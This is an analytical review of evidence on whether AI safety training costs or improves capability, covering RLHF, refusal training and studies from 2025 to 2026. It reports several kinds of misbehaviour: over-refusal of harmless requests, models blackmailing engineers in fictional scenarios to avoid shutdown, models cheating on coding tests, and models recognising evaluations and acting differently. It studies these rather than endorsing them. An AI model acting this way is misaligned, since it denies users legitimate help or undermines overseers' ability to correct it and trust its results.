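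Researchers must set the equivalence margin before they see the results, and it must be narrow enough for the purpose. Singh examined 16 claims that a compressed model, which stores its weights less precisely to save memory, was equivalent to the original. None used a margin set in advance. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, uses a margin of 10 points for the difference between the languages, but a margin that size is far too wide for an alignment tax. In *PRISM* (2026), the researchers added a margin of 7 points after seeing their main results, and they rightly call that analysis exploratory.

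Testing on many benchmarks also increases the risk of a false positive. If a measure has no effect and a developer tries 20 independent benchmarks at the usual threshold of 0.05, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one will show a significant gain. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.0025 here. The Holm correction, which *NOLLI* uses, is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 / 20, the next with 0.05 / 19 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold. A developer can also name one overall score in advance and treat the rest as background. The claim that a measure does not lower performance on any of the 20 benchmarks needs no correction, because all 20 equivalence tests have to succeed.

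### What to measure besides accuracy

Popular benchmarks may no longer separate good models. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a study of 60 widely used benchmarks, which found that the leading models' scores were close together on 29 of them. Such a test could fail to show a loss. Safety training could also change several qualities that a score for correct answers doesn't measure.

Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right on 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence. A version that is equally accurate but gives every answer with full confidence is less useful, because the user cannot tell which answers to check.

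Variety matters when people want several ideas or let a model try a problem repeatedly. Two models might each answer half of all questions correctly on the first attempt, and so get the same score on a test that allows only one. If the first model always repeats its answer, it still solves only half of the questions after ten attempts. If the second has an independent, even chance of being right on every attempt, it solves 99.9 per cent of them within ten.

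Long tasks magnify small differences. If one mistake ruins a task of 100 steps, a model that completes each step correctly 99.5 per cent of the time finishes the task in 61 per cent of cases. At 99 per cent per step, it finishes only 37 per cent. A test of 1,000 single questions would probably miss this half-point tax, which grows to 24 points over the whole task. An unnecessary refusal at any step can also ruin the task.

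Over-refusal needs its own test because ordinary benchmarks rarely contain anything that sounds dangerous. Yoon and colleagues used three collections of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill (stop) a Python program. They asked another AI model to judge which version's answer was more helpful, and showed it each pair in both orders. On two of the collections, differences in refusal rates explained little of the loss in helpfulness. Even when both versions answered, the safety-trained one tended to give less usable and less complete information, which would not show up in a count of refusals.

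AI judges can introduce errors, such as a bias towards long answers. When Yoon and colleagues compared only answers of similar length, the extra penalty for users of other languages shrank by about 30 per cent. They also asked three native speakers to judge about 100 pairs of answers each. When neither the person nor the AI judge called a tie, they chose the same answer 88 to 93 per cent of the time.

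### Did the measure make the model safer?

A safety measure that does nothing will also pass a well-designed equivalence test, so any claim about a measure's tax needs evidence from the same two versions that safety improved. Yoon and colleagues plotted the safety gain beside the tax for every language. Safety training seemed to carry a low tax for Qwen3 in several languages other than English, but this was because it had largely failed to take effect there, which left users of those languages exposed to more harmful answers.

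A model's answers to questions about its principles are weak evidence of safety. Baines and colleagues gave two copies of their charter-trained model slightly different examples of the task. In one set, 2 per cent of the examples favoured profit over the charter. In conversation, the two copies endorsed the charter about equally often. When they had to choose between the charter and profit, one followed the charter in 90 per cent of cases and the other in 13 per cent.

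Behavioural tests can also mislead. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, warns that a model may recognise a test and act differently in real use. The institute collected tasks from real use to check whether its test environments were recognisable as tests. If safety training mainly teaches a model to spot tests, the model's safety score will rise without any benefit to users.

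Safety tests also need enough attempts. If a model gives no harmful answers in 300 attempts, its true rate could still be as high as 1 per cent. A version that gives harmful answers 1 per cent of the time and one that almost never does could both get a perfect score, so the developer would not know whether accepting the tax had made the model safer.

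## Does reinforcement learning from human feedback show that safety pays?

Advocates of a negative alignment tax cite RLHF more often than any other technique. The original evidence comes from researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, who in 2021 began publishing comparisons of large models with and without alignment training. They reported both gains and losses, but most of their comparisons changed a model's safety and usefulness at the same time.

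### Anthropic's alignment bonus

In Anthropic's first study, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) used a prompt instead of RLHF. The prompt was about 4,600 words long and contained 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. They tested it on models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

On two tests of writing Python code, the prompt lowered the scores of the smaller models and raised those of the two largest, which had 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it lowered scores slightly at every size. The assistant in the prompt never refused a harmful request. Prompted models still did better on questions about harm, but the better code more likely came from the prompt's examples of competent help than from anything in it about safety.

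In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) then applied RLHF to models of the same sizes. They paid crowdworkers to talk to the models and compare pairs of answers. In some conversations, the workers asked for help and chose the more helpful answer. In others, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful answer, so that training could teach the model to avoid such answers.

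Models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters lost capability on a wide range of tests. The two largest models improved on every benchmark except a trivia quiz, and Bai and colleagues called these gains "alignment bonuses". They cautioned that the data may have been less suitable for smaller models, because the crowdworkers had compared answers written almost entirely by 52-billion-parameter models.

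The RLHF bonus appeared when a model had to answer a question without any examples, but the raw model did equally well when the prompt included a few solved questions. The raw model apparently had the knowledge already and needed examples to show what kind of answer the test required, which RLHF had taught in advance. That training is valuable to users, who rarely supply solved examples, but the bonus doesn't mean that RLHF added knowledge.

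In the other result, RLHF modestly raised the large models' scores on a programming test, but giving the raw models a prompt with a couple of coding examples raised their scores slightly more. RLHF therefore carries a small alignment tax on coding when the comparison is a well-prompted raw model.

### Losses at OpenAI and a partial remedy

OpenAI's results show that size alone does not prevent a tax. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT by training it to imitate good answers written by contractors, then applying RLHF. The table gives scores for the largest version, with 175 billion parameters, when the prompt contained no solved examples. The first two rows show the percentage of correct answers, and the others show overlap with a reference answer.

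| Test | GPT-3 | After RLHF | After RLHF mixed with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| RTE (whether a conclusion follows) | 56.3 | 70.4 | 66.8 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (reading and reasoning with numbers) | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French-to-English translation | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

The last column shows the remedy. During RLHF, Ouyang and colleagues also kept training the model to predict ordinary text from GPT-3's original data. In simplified form, the training maximised

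predicted human preference − β × drift from the starting model + γ × fit to pretraining text,

where β and γ set the importance of the second and third terms. They used eight pretraining examples for every RLHF example, which doubled the training time. On a smaller model they also tried raising β a hundredfold, to keep the model close to its starting point. This failed to repair the losses and made the answers less attractive to the preference model.

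Mixing in pretraining text recovered nearly 80 per cent of the performance lost on SQuAD and about 70 per cent in translation, but only 15 per cent on DROP. With solved examples in the prompt, performance on SQuAD recovered completely and the DROP score came within 2 points of GPT-3's.

RLHF by itself lowered GPT-3's HellaSwag score by 3.8 points. InstructGPT scored 2.6 points above GPT-3 only when Ouyang and colleagues added more pretraining text. To attribute any of that gain to alignment, they would have to compare InstructGPT with a GPT-3 trained on the same extra text without RLHF.

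Anthropic's large models improved on HellaSwag after RLHF, so the result also depends on how a developer does the training. The choice of tests matters too: Anthropic's average consisted largely of multiple-choice questions, whereas OpenAI's largest losses came on tests that required the model to write an answer.

In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4's average score on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams barely changed, from 73.7 per cent before RLHF to 74.0 per cent after it. But calibration became much worse. On a sample of academic questions, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy grew from less than 1 percentage point to about 7. The finished GPT-4 was far easier to use than its base model, as AE Studio pointed out, but the exam results don't suggest that it knew more.

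*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) used a better baseline. The researchers first trained a 3-billion-parameter model to follow instructions, then applied RLHF and measured only the changes after that point. Scores on translation and reading comprehension fell steadily as RLHF continued. Scores on common-sense reasoning rose at first and then fell, so a researcher who stopped early and tested only common sense would have reported a negative tax.

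The most effective remedy they found was to average the weights of the model before and after RLHF:

new weights = (1 − α) × weights before + α × weights after.

With α at 0.5, a weight that RLHF had moved from 0.2 to 0.6 becomes 0.4. Averaging gave up some of the gain in human preference, but it balanced preference and other skills better than nearly every alternative. Averaging only the model's lower layers, which process the text first, improved both preference and the other skills, so some of the tax was avoidable. Lin and colleagues confirmed the method on a 7-billion-parameter model, which is still below the size at which the performance losses in Anthropic's models disappeared.

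### Separating helpfulness from harmlessness

Anthropic used RLHF to train models to be helpful and harmless at the same time, so only a comparison with a model trained just to be helpful can isolate the effect of the harmlessness training. The benchmark scores that Bai and colleagues published compare the raw model with the version trained for both, so they can't show whether the harmlessness training helped or hurt performance.

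InstructGPT comes closer to a test of helpfulness alone. Its contractors considered harm when they compared answers, but Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness during training when the two conflicted. When a user asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, the finished model offered several suggestions. It produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when told to be respectful. It was no less toxic than GPT-3 without that instruction, and much more toxic when told to be offensive.

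Yet people preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85 per cent of the time, and to those of GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt 71 per cent of the time. A model could evidently gain most of RLHF's usefulness without learning to refuse harmful requests.

Bai and colleagues compared a model trained only for helpfulness with one trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers judging only helpfulness preferred the helpful-only model. That model was also far easier to provoke into harmful behaviour, and Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes the model trained for both as significantly more harmless. Harmlessness training therefore reduced harmful behaviour but made the model somewhat less helpful.

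A separate test, which compared each model's answers with those of professional writers, gave the opposite result. Crowdworkers preferred the model trained to be both helpful and harmless to the writers 56 per cent of the time, and the helpful-only model 51 per cent of the time. Bai and colleagues suspected that this was because the writers' questions differed from the crowdworkers' usual conversations. Comparing the two models directly is better evidence than comparing each with the writers, but the reversal suggests that the tax was small enough to depend on the questions.

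Part of the tax came from the way Anthropic collected its data. Crowdworkers trying to provoke the model chose the *more* harmful answer, so the model learned what to avoid without examples of good responses to harmful requests. A bare "I can't answer that" was enough for a high harmlessness score. Some early versions recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Training on a larger share of ordinary requests partly solved the problem, and Bai and colleagues planned to collect examples of the best possible reply.

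The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness was also weaker in larger models. Bai and colleagues varied the weight given to harmlessness when training the preference models, which score answers during RLHF. A tenfold increase made the smallest preference model 7.4 per cent less accurate at judging helpfulness, but the largest only 1.5 per cent less accurate. Better data and larger models may therefore bring the tax of harmlessness close to zero, but neither result suggests that it would become negative.

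### Safety scores that measure capability

The comparisons so far treat safety and capability as different things. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety benchmarks measure something different from capability. They define the term as presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety.

They took 26 chat models and their scores on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. After putting the benchmarks on a common scale, they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model. The capability score of model i is

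w₁zᵢ₁ + w₂zᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂zᵢ₁₂,

where each z is the model's rescaled result on one benchmark and each w is that benchmark's weight. This single number captured about 71 per cent of the variation among the models. Ren and colleagues then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means that the rankings are identical, and −1 that they are opposite.

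| Safety benchmark | A high score means that the model | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | understands long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | gives answers of the kind people prefer | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | wins users' votes against other models | 0.62 |
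| Discrim-Eval | treats demographic groups alike | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | resists prompts designed to defeat its refusals | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | doesn't simply repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues counted correlations below 0.40 as low. They concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely measured capability.

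The choice of formula can also decide the result. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a purer measure of calibration error had a correlation of only 0.20. Suppose one model is always 90 per cent confident and is right 90 per cent of the time, and another is always 60 per cent confident and is right 60 per cent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the Brier score includes a term equal to accuracy × (1 − accuracy), which is 0.09 for the first model and 0.24 for the second. Since a lower score is better, the more accurate model appears better calibrated.

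A developer who counts TruthfulQA as a safety benchmark can produce a negative tax without any safety measure, because training a larger model on more data would usually raise both its TruthfulQA score and its capability score. A technique that does only this is ordinary progress. Ren and colleagues give the example of a bias test in which the context makes the right answer clear. Its designers included it as a check on a harder, ambiguous version. Its scores have a correlation of 0.77 with capability, yet Google DeepMind had reported such results as evidence of safety.

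The correlations do not prove that RLHF is a case of safetywashing. They describe differences between models, whereas a tax is the effect of one technique on one model. InstructGPT gave true and informative answers on TruthfulQA 7 to 44 percentage points more often than GPT-3, depending on the prompt, but its reading comprehension got worse. A general rise in capability cannot explain both results, so RLHF improved truthfulness specifically. But truthfulness is also something customers want, and improving it provides little evidence about harms that require competence. More capable models tend to know more about weapons, so a measure that removes such knowledge is much less likely to produce a negative tax.

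### Does universal adoption settle the question?

AE Studio replies, in *The case for a negative alignment tax*, that every major laboratory adopted RLHF, including some that seemed to care little about alignment. On this view, it doesn't matter which part of the training produced the gain, because safety research supplied a method that proved beneficial.

The InstructGPT results support much of the case for a negative alignment tax, even against the stricter baseline of ordinary capability training. Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks with instructions. On requests like those of OpenAI's customers, people preferred InstructGPT to these versions 78 and 79 per cent of the time. They also preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Training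 the largest InstructGPT with RLHF took less than 2 per cent of the computing power that OpenAI had used to pretrain GPT-3, so a company that cared only about its product had good reason to use the method.

A reader who disputed the post also conceded that raters will probably reward answers that are both useful and decent if the developer doesn't tell them what to look for, and that separating the two takes extra work. In that case, training for usefulness also produces some safety without added effort. But the extra work of separating them is modest. Anthropic collected the two kinds of judgement separately from the start, and OpenAI told its contractors which to put first.

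The reply is therefore right about research, since work that began with safety in mind produced a commercially valuable technique. It doesn't hold for harmlessness, because a company can adopt RLHF and leave the harmlessness data out. RLHF can even train a model toward the opposite goal. Bai and colleagues recall that researchers once accidentally reversed a sign in their code and trained a model to produce negative sentiment. AE Studio wanted techniques that draw developers away from unsafe AI, but RLHF also makes an assistant more useful when it is compliant and dangerous.

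Companies that sell chatbots train them to refuse some requests, but their reasons may include the law, their reputation or concern about harm. Bai and colleagues expected aligned models to be easier to deploy, which could make harmlessness profitable even if it lowers helpfulness. Benchmark scores cannot show whether harmlessness is profitable, and the adoption of RLHF as a whole doesn't show that it is.

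Later methods have made helpfulness training easier to separate from harmlessness training. In *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic used human feedback to train a purely helpful model, then trained it to be harmless using feedback from an AI. A developer who works in this order can test the model before and after the second stage to measure that stage's tax directly. Comparing a raw model with a finished one has become less informative, because post-training now often includes reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. A 10-point gain over the raw model might have come from RLHF in 2022, but today it could come from training unrelated to human preferences or safety.

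## What have experiments with safety training found since 2025?

Most of the recent experiments start from a model that can already follow instructions or reason, so the measured effect of safety training no longer includes the gain from learning to answer questions. The measured effects range from a loss of 31 points to a gain of 7.

### Losses in reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out a long series of steps before it answers. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a model can learn to refuse harmful requests without getting worse at reasoning. They used s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made by training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on worked examples.

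Huang and colleagues trained two copies of s1.1-32B for five epochs, each on a different set of 1,000 safety examples. In one set, DirectRefusal, every harmful question is paired with a short, fixed thought and a refusal. The other set, drawn from the SafeChain dataset, contains long chains of reasoning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three tests and the percentage of harmful answers to 1,000 harmful questions.

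| Version | AIME 2024 (competition maths) | GPQA (graduate-level science) | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| After SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Ten minutes of training on the DirectRefusal dataset left the model worse at reasoning than it was before it had been trained to reason. Training on the SafeChain dataset instead lowered its reasoning score by only 7.1 points, but it also only halved the number of harmful answers.

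The 7.1-point average slightly overstates SafeChain's loss. Almost half of it comes from a 10-point drop on AIME 2024, which has only 30 questions, so that drop amounts to three more wrong answers. If every question counts equally, the loss is 5.2 points for SafeChain and 37 for DirectRefusal.

Neither figure isolates the effect of the safety content, because Huang and colleagues did not train a neutral version for comparison. A model that sees the same short thought thousands of times may learn to think less about everything. Training on 1,000 harmless questions with equally short thoughts would show whether this happened. But length is probably not the whole explanation. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites other research in which shorter reasoning gave a better balance between safety and reasoning ability.

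Huang and colleagues suggested that safety examples do less damage when they resemble what the model would write itself. A DeepSeek model lost only 1 point on GPQA after training on SafeChain, which another DeepSeek model had generated, but its share of harmful answers fell only from 51 to 42 per cent. Another model, LIMO32B, lost 8 points on GPQA and gave slightly more harmful answers than before.

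These results contradict an earlier claim of a negative tax. SafeChain had reported that training on its dataset improved reasoning on some benchmarks, whereas Huang and colleagues found losses on all three benchmarks they used. They trained on only part of the dataset, so this was not an exact replication, but it shows that the reported gain does not hold generally.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) goes too far in the other direction by defining the safety tax as a loss that safety training "inevitably" causes. This assumes a result that experiments are supposed to test.

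### Treating the loss as forgetting

In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun and colleagues attribute part of the tax to forgetting. Each training step uses a gradient, which shows how to change the model's weights to do better on the current examples. When those are safety examples, the step may also change weights that the model needs for other skills.

To prevent this, Sun and colleagues also calculate gradients from small samples of general data, one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness. They then remove from the safety gradient whatever lies in the same directions:

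g′ = g − Σ ⟨g, uⱼ⟩ uⱼ,

where g is the safety gradient and the uⱼ are perpendicular directions, each of length 1, that represent the general data. If there is one general direction, (1, 0), and the safety gradient is (3, 4), the model moves along (0, 4) instead. For small steps, its performance on the general samples should hardly change.

The formula also turns (−3, 4) into (0, 4), so it removes the shared part whether it would have harmed or improved the general skill. The method is therefore designed for a tax of zero and would also remove any negative tax.

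Sun and colleagues trained two instruction-tuned models, an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen, on 10,000 safety examples. The models first learned to imitate good answers and then learned from pairs of better and worse answers. The table averages the models' published scores on four safety tests and six general ones.

| Version | Safety | General ability | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
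| Llama at the start | 62.7 | 49.3 | |
| After ordinary safety training | 79.7 | 43.1 | 6.3 |
| After constrained safety training | 80.0 | 47.9 | 1.4 |
| Qwen at the start | 55.8 | 56.9 | |
| After ordinary safety training | 88.4 | 51.8 | 5.1 |
| After constrained safety training | 87.8 | 55.0 | 1.9 |

Sun and colleagues also tried each kind of training alone, which makes six comparisons in all. The tax was positive in every one, ranging from 1.7 to 9.0 points without the constraint and from 0.1 to 1.9 with it.

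Sun and colleagues report an "average gain" of 42.7 per cent for Qwen and 33.0 per cent for Llama after both kinds of constrained training. These figures average the percentage changes on all ten tests, including the safety tests. Five of Qwen's six general scores fell, and 70 per cent of its gain came from one safety test, on which its score rose from 16.0 to 63.6. Llama's score on a hard factual quiz rose from 1.9 to 3.3 out of 100, which counts as a gain of 73 per cent. Sun and colleagues advise readers to consult the individual scores. Quoting the summary figure as a gain in capability would imply a negative tax, which the general test results contradict.

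The only hint of a real gain came from the smallest model tested, a Qwen with half a billion parameters. After constrained imitation training, it improved on all four of the general tests reported for it, by an average of 0.7 points. But a 3-billion-parameter Qwen got worse on all four, by an average of 1.1 points. Without confidence intervals, both changes could be noise.

With the constraint, one training run took 2 hours 56 minutes instead of 1 hour 49 minutes, so part of the performance tax became a development tax. The method protects only the skills that the general samples represent. When Sun and colleagues used only the helpfulness sample, Qwen's score on the factual quiz fell from 3.3 to 1.9. They list better compute-matched baselines as future work.

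### Changing what a model reads

Developers can also introduce safety material before post-training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn to misbehave from text about misbehaving AI. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, or fragments of text. They trained one model on ordinary web text, another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI filtered out, and a third on the ordinary text plus articles, stories and papers in which an AI faced a high-stakes decision and behaved well. Other AI models wrote these added documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the third model's training text.

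Tice and colleagues then gave the models a choice between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios. The ordinary model chose the bad action 45 per cent of the time, the filtered model 31 per cent and the model with the extra documents 9 per cent. Many of the documents described situations like those in the questions, but the effect also appeared on 1,503 questions with no matching documents, where the rates were 40, 22 and 6 per cent. It also persisted after post-training. However, the tests used multiple-choice questions, and Tice and colleagues point out that models of this size cannot carry out more complicated kinds of misbehaviour.

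After identical post-training, the ordinary model averaged 49 per cent on seven capability benchmarks and the filtered model averaged 48. The model trained on the extra documents throughout pretraining averaged 45, and two further models trained on them only near the end averaged 47.

The 4-point loss is about 8 per cent of the ordinary model's score, though Tice and colleagues call it a minimal safety tax. The losses were uneven. Scores fell by 11 points on tests of elementary science and physical common sense when the documents were present throughout training. Adding the documents late lowered scores by 6 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, though Tice and colleagues describe the MMLU results as largely consistent. None of these models would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 1 point.

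It is less clear that the good behaviour in the documents caused the loss. Each model took about 20,000 hours of processor time, so Tice and colleagues could not repeat the training to see how much scores vary by chance. They also suggest that the web text was already tuned to several of these benchmarks, so that adding almost any other text could lower the scores. Training a model on the same amount of AI-written text about a neutral subject would test this. Tice and colleagues had trained a close substitute, a model trained on documents about AIs behaving badly, but they did not include it in the capability comparison after post-training.

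The design was otherwise good. Tice and colleagues taught every model the multiple-choice format in advance, so that none had an advantage in the tests, and asked each safety question in eight forms.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) also used written material to shape behaviour. It followed experiments in which models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Training on documents that explained the reasons for good behaviour improved behaviour in new situations more than training on demonstrations alone, and some of the benefit remained after later reinforcement learning. This is evidence that the measure works, but whether its alignment tax is negative depends on how the same training affects the model's other abilities.

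### A gain over ordinary training

OpenAI has published stronger evidence for a negative tax. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues trained a model on a mixture of 95 per cent ordinary reinforcement learning and 5 per cent realistic conversations in which the model was rewarded for 15 "beneficial traits", such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction or shutdown. The baseline model started from the same point and used the same amount of computing power, all for ordinary training.

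This is the stricter of the two baselines. The table gives the results in per cent.

| Test | Ordinary training only | With beneficial traits | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 71.5 | 76.2 | +4.7 (2.2 to 7.1) |
| HMMT (competition maths) | 66.2 | 71.0 | +4.8 (−1.1 to 10.7) |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 23.4 | 30.5 | +7.1 (4.8 to 9.4) |
| Instruction following | 16.4 | 17.6 | +1.2 (−3.5 to 5.9) |

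The gains on GPQA and SWE-Bench Pro remain statistically significant after correction for four tests. Jagadeesh and colleagues conclude only that they found no evidence of lost capability, though their results support a stronger claim.

The model also became safer by most measures. It beat the baseline on 44 of 53 tests related to alignment and did significantly worse on only three. The average gain across all 53 was 9.1 points. On the 16 tests that used data from real use of OpenAI's products, the average gain was 3.6 points, which implies about 11.5 on the other 37. The model therefore improved in realistic conditions too, but the gain may be smaller than artificial tests suggest.

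There are three reasons to be careful about the capability gain. The first is that it could be due to chance differences between training runs. Jagadeesh and colleagues compare one trained model with one baseline, so their intervals do not account for this variation. If repeated runs varied with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the GPQA gain would no longer be significant. The SWE-Bench Pro gain would remain significant up to a standard deviation of about 2.4 points.

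It is also unclear which part of the new training produced the gain. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained a control model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness. The control did not improve significantly on any of ten alignment and health tests, while the model rewarded for beneficial traits improved on seven. This is good evidence that the rewards made the model safer, but the researchers do not report the control's scores on GPQA or SWE-Bench Pro. The conversations covered mathematics, science and engineering, so practice in those subjects might have raised scores on both tests regardless of the rewards.

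Finally, some of the traits are not about safety, such as "dense usefulness" (packing practical value into a short answer) and "bounded initiative" (moving an ambiguous task forward). A company that cared only about its product would also reward these traits.

The safety part could plausibly have helped by making the model cheat less. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to cheat on programming tasks, for example by making a test pass without solving the problem. In one published example, the baseline suggested replacing a program's real output with a constant to satisfy a test, while the other model proposed building a working classifier. Even a model whose beneficial-trait training covered only health avoided cheating on an impossible coding task 40 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for the baseline. A model that cheats less may solve more real problems, in which case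 the training would be removing something like Porter's waste. This might explain the gain in software engineering, but it explains the gain on science questions less naturally.

### Is "more beneficial" different from "more aligned"?

Jagadeesh and colleagues measured benefit with ten tests of advice on health and mental health, and their model beat the baseline on nine. But their 53 alignment-related tests also cover health and mental health, so the benefit and alignment results are not independent. Some of the health tests also reward accurate medical knowledge, which is a capability.

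Across 13 OpenAI models, the average correlation between alignment tests was 0.107, and it fell to 0.063 after controlling for capability. Some of what the alignment tests have in common is therefore general capability. The four tests in the table are the only measure of capability that is clearly separate from the alignment tests, and they don't cover some of the downsides for users.

One such drawback is that the refusal rate in everyday conversations rose from 1.5 to 2.7 per cent. Jagadeesh and colleagues show that refusals do not explain the alignment gains. Where both models answered, the new one scored higher on 19 of 20 tests, and its average gain across all 20 was 11 points. However, seven of the tests measured traits that the training had rewarded. The average gain was 20 points on those seven and 6 on the other thirteen.

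### Costs that depend on the subject

An average can also hide a large loss of helpfulness on a few subjects. Zahraei and colleagues asked 26 models 864 survey questions about the Middle East and North Africa and compared the answers with those of people in 16 countries. Instruction-tuned models refused 12.4 per cent of harmless questions, such as how important family is, and 23.9 per cent of questions on subjects that safety training often targets, such as religious tolerance and attitudes to homosexuality.

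Zahraei and colleagues call the 11.5-point difference a safety tax, but they measured it between two kinds of question rather than two versions of a model. Their evidence that later training caused the refusals comes from models with published training stages, such as OLMo-32B, which refused more often after later training although its answers were no less accurate.

Even when a model refused to answer, Zahraei and colleagues could read the probabilities it had given to the possible answers. On average, these hidden answers matched the survey results more closely than the models' open answers did, scoring 0.718 against 0.690 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The hidden answers were also closer for 19 of the 23 models with alignment training.

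This comparison has a selection effect, since the questions the models refused may have been easier than the ones they answered. The result also rests on 29 questions, and the difference in average accuracy disappeared on a broader set of 222. Zahraei and colleagues provide better evidence. When they removed the internal signal for refusal, the model gave the answer it had been withholding. The training had apparently blocked the knowledge without erasing it. In such cases, a developer may be able to reduce the tax without teaching the model anything new. For example, asking the model how an average citizen would respond recovered some of the answers.

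The alignment tax also differed between countries. Models matched Palestinian opinion most accurately, but refused questions about Palestinians most often, 35 per cent of the time. ALLaM-7B, a model that specialises in Arabic, had the largest tax, at 37.6 points. GPT-5 had almost no tax and gave the most accurate answers on sensitive subjects, so a large tax is not inevitable. But GPT-5 differs from the other models in many ways, so this does not show that safety training made it more accurate.

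### Costs that depend on the language

Yoon and colleagues had an AI judge compare safety-trained models with refusal-free copies. Their figures show a higher alignment tax in other languages than in English for two of the four model families, although they concluded that it was consistently higher. The table gives the average difference from English for Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, in percentage points. A positive number means a higher tax than in English.

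| Model | All answers | Answers of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | +19.3 | +13.3 |
| Qwen2.5 | +10.9 | +8.0 |
| Llama-3.3 | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3 | −10.3 | −5.9 |

The tax can be higher in other languages than in English and still be negative. In a check on three of the model families, the judge preferred the safety-trained models to the refusal-free copies in 68 per cent of comparisons in English, 64 per cent in Chinese, 59 per cent in Thai and 56 per cent in Korean. Taken literally, the tax was negative in all four languages, though the gain was smaller outside English. But the safety-trained models may have won partly because removing refusals had damaged the copies.

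Yoon and colleagues avoided this problem by training a matched pair of models, one with English safety examples and the other with ordinary examples. In English, the judge preferred the model without safety training in 57.9 per cent of comparisons, which is a positive tax. In Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai, it preferred that model in only 39.5 to 43.8 per cent, which is a negative tax.

Yoon and colleagues' explanation, that the safety training barely took effect outside English, could account for a result close to 50 per cent but not for results around 40, which mean that the safety-trained version gave better answers. This gain may have come from the quality of the writing in the safety examples and not from safety. Those examples may have contained fuller or better-written answers than the ordinary ones, and the model may have carried this style over into other languages.

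### Do the gains come from weaker experiments?

The table sets out the main comparisons.

| Study | Safety measure | Sign of the tax | Size | Strength of the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Short, fixed refusals | Positive | 30.9 points | Weak: no neutral version |
| Huang and colleagues | SafeChain | Positive | 7.1 points | Weak: no neutral version |
| Sun and colleagues | Ordinary safety training | Positive | 1.7 to 9.0 points | Weak: no neutral version or intervals |
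| Sun and colleagues | Constrained safety training | Positive | 0.1 to 1.9 points | Weak: no neutral version or intervals |
| Tice and colleagues | Documents about well-behaved AI | Positive | 2 to 4 points | Moderate: trained from scratch, but one run each and no neutral text |
| Tice and colleagues | Filtering out discussion of AI | Unclear | About 1 point | Moderate: one run each |
| Jagadeesh and colleagues | Rewards for beneficial traits | Negative on two tests, unclear on two | 4.7 and 7.1 points | Strongest: equal computing power and intervals, but one run each |
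| Zahraei and colleagues | Post-training of released models | Positive | 11.5 points more refusals | Weak: compares questions, not versions |
| Yoon and colleagues | Safety training of released models | Negative | Judge preferred the safer model in 56 to 68% of comparisons | Weak: the refusal-free copies may be damaged |
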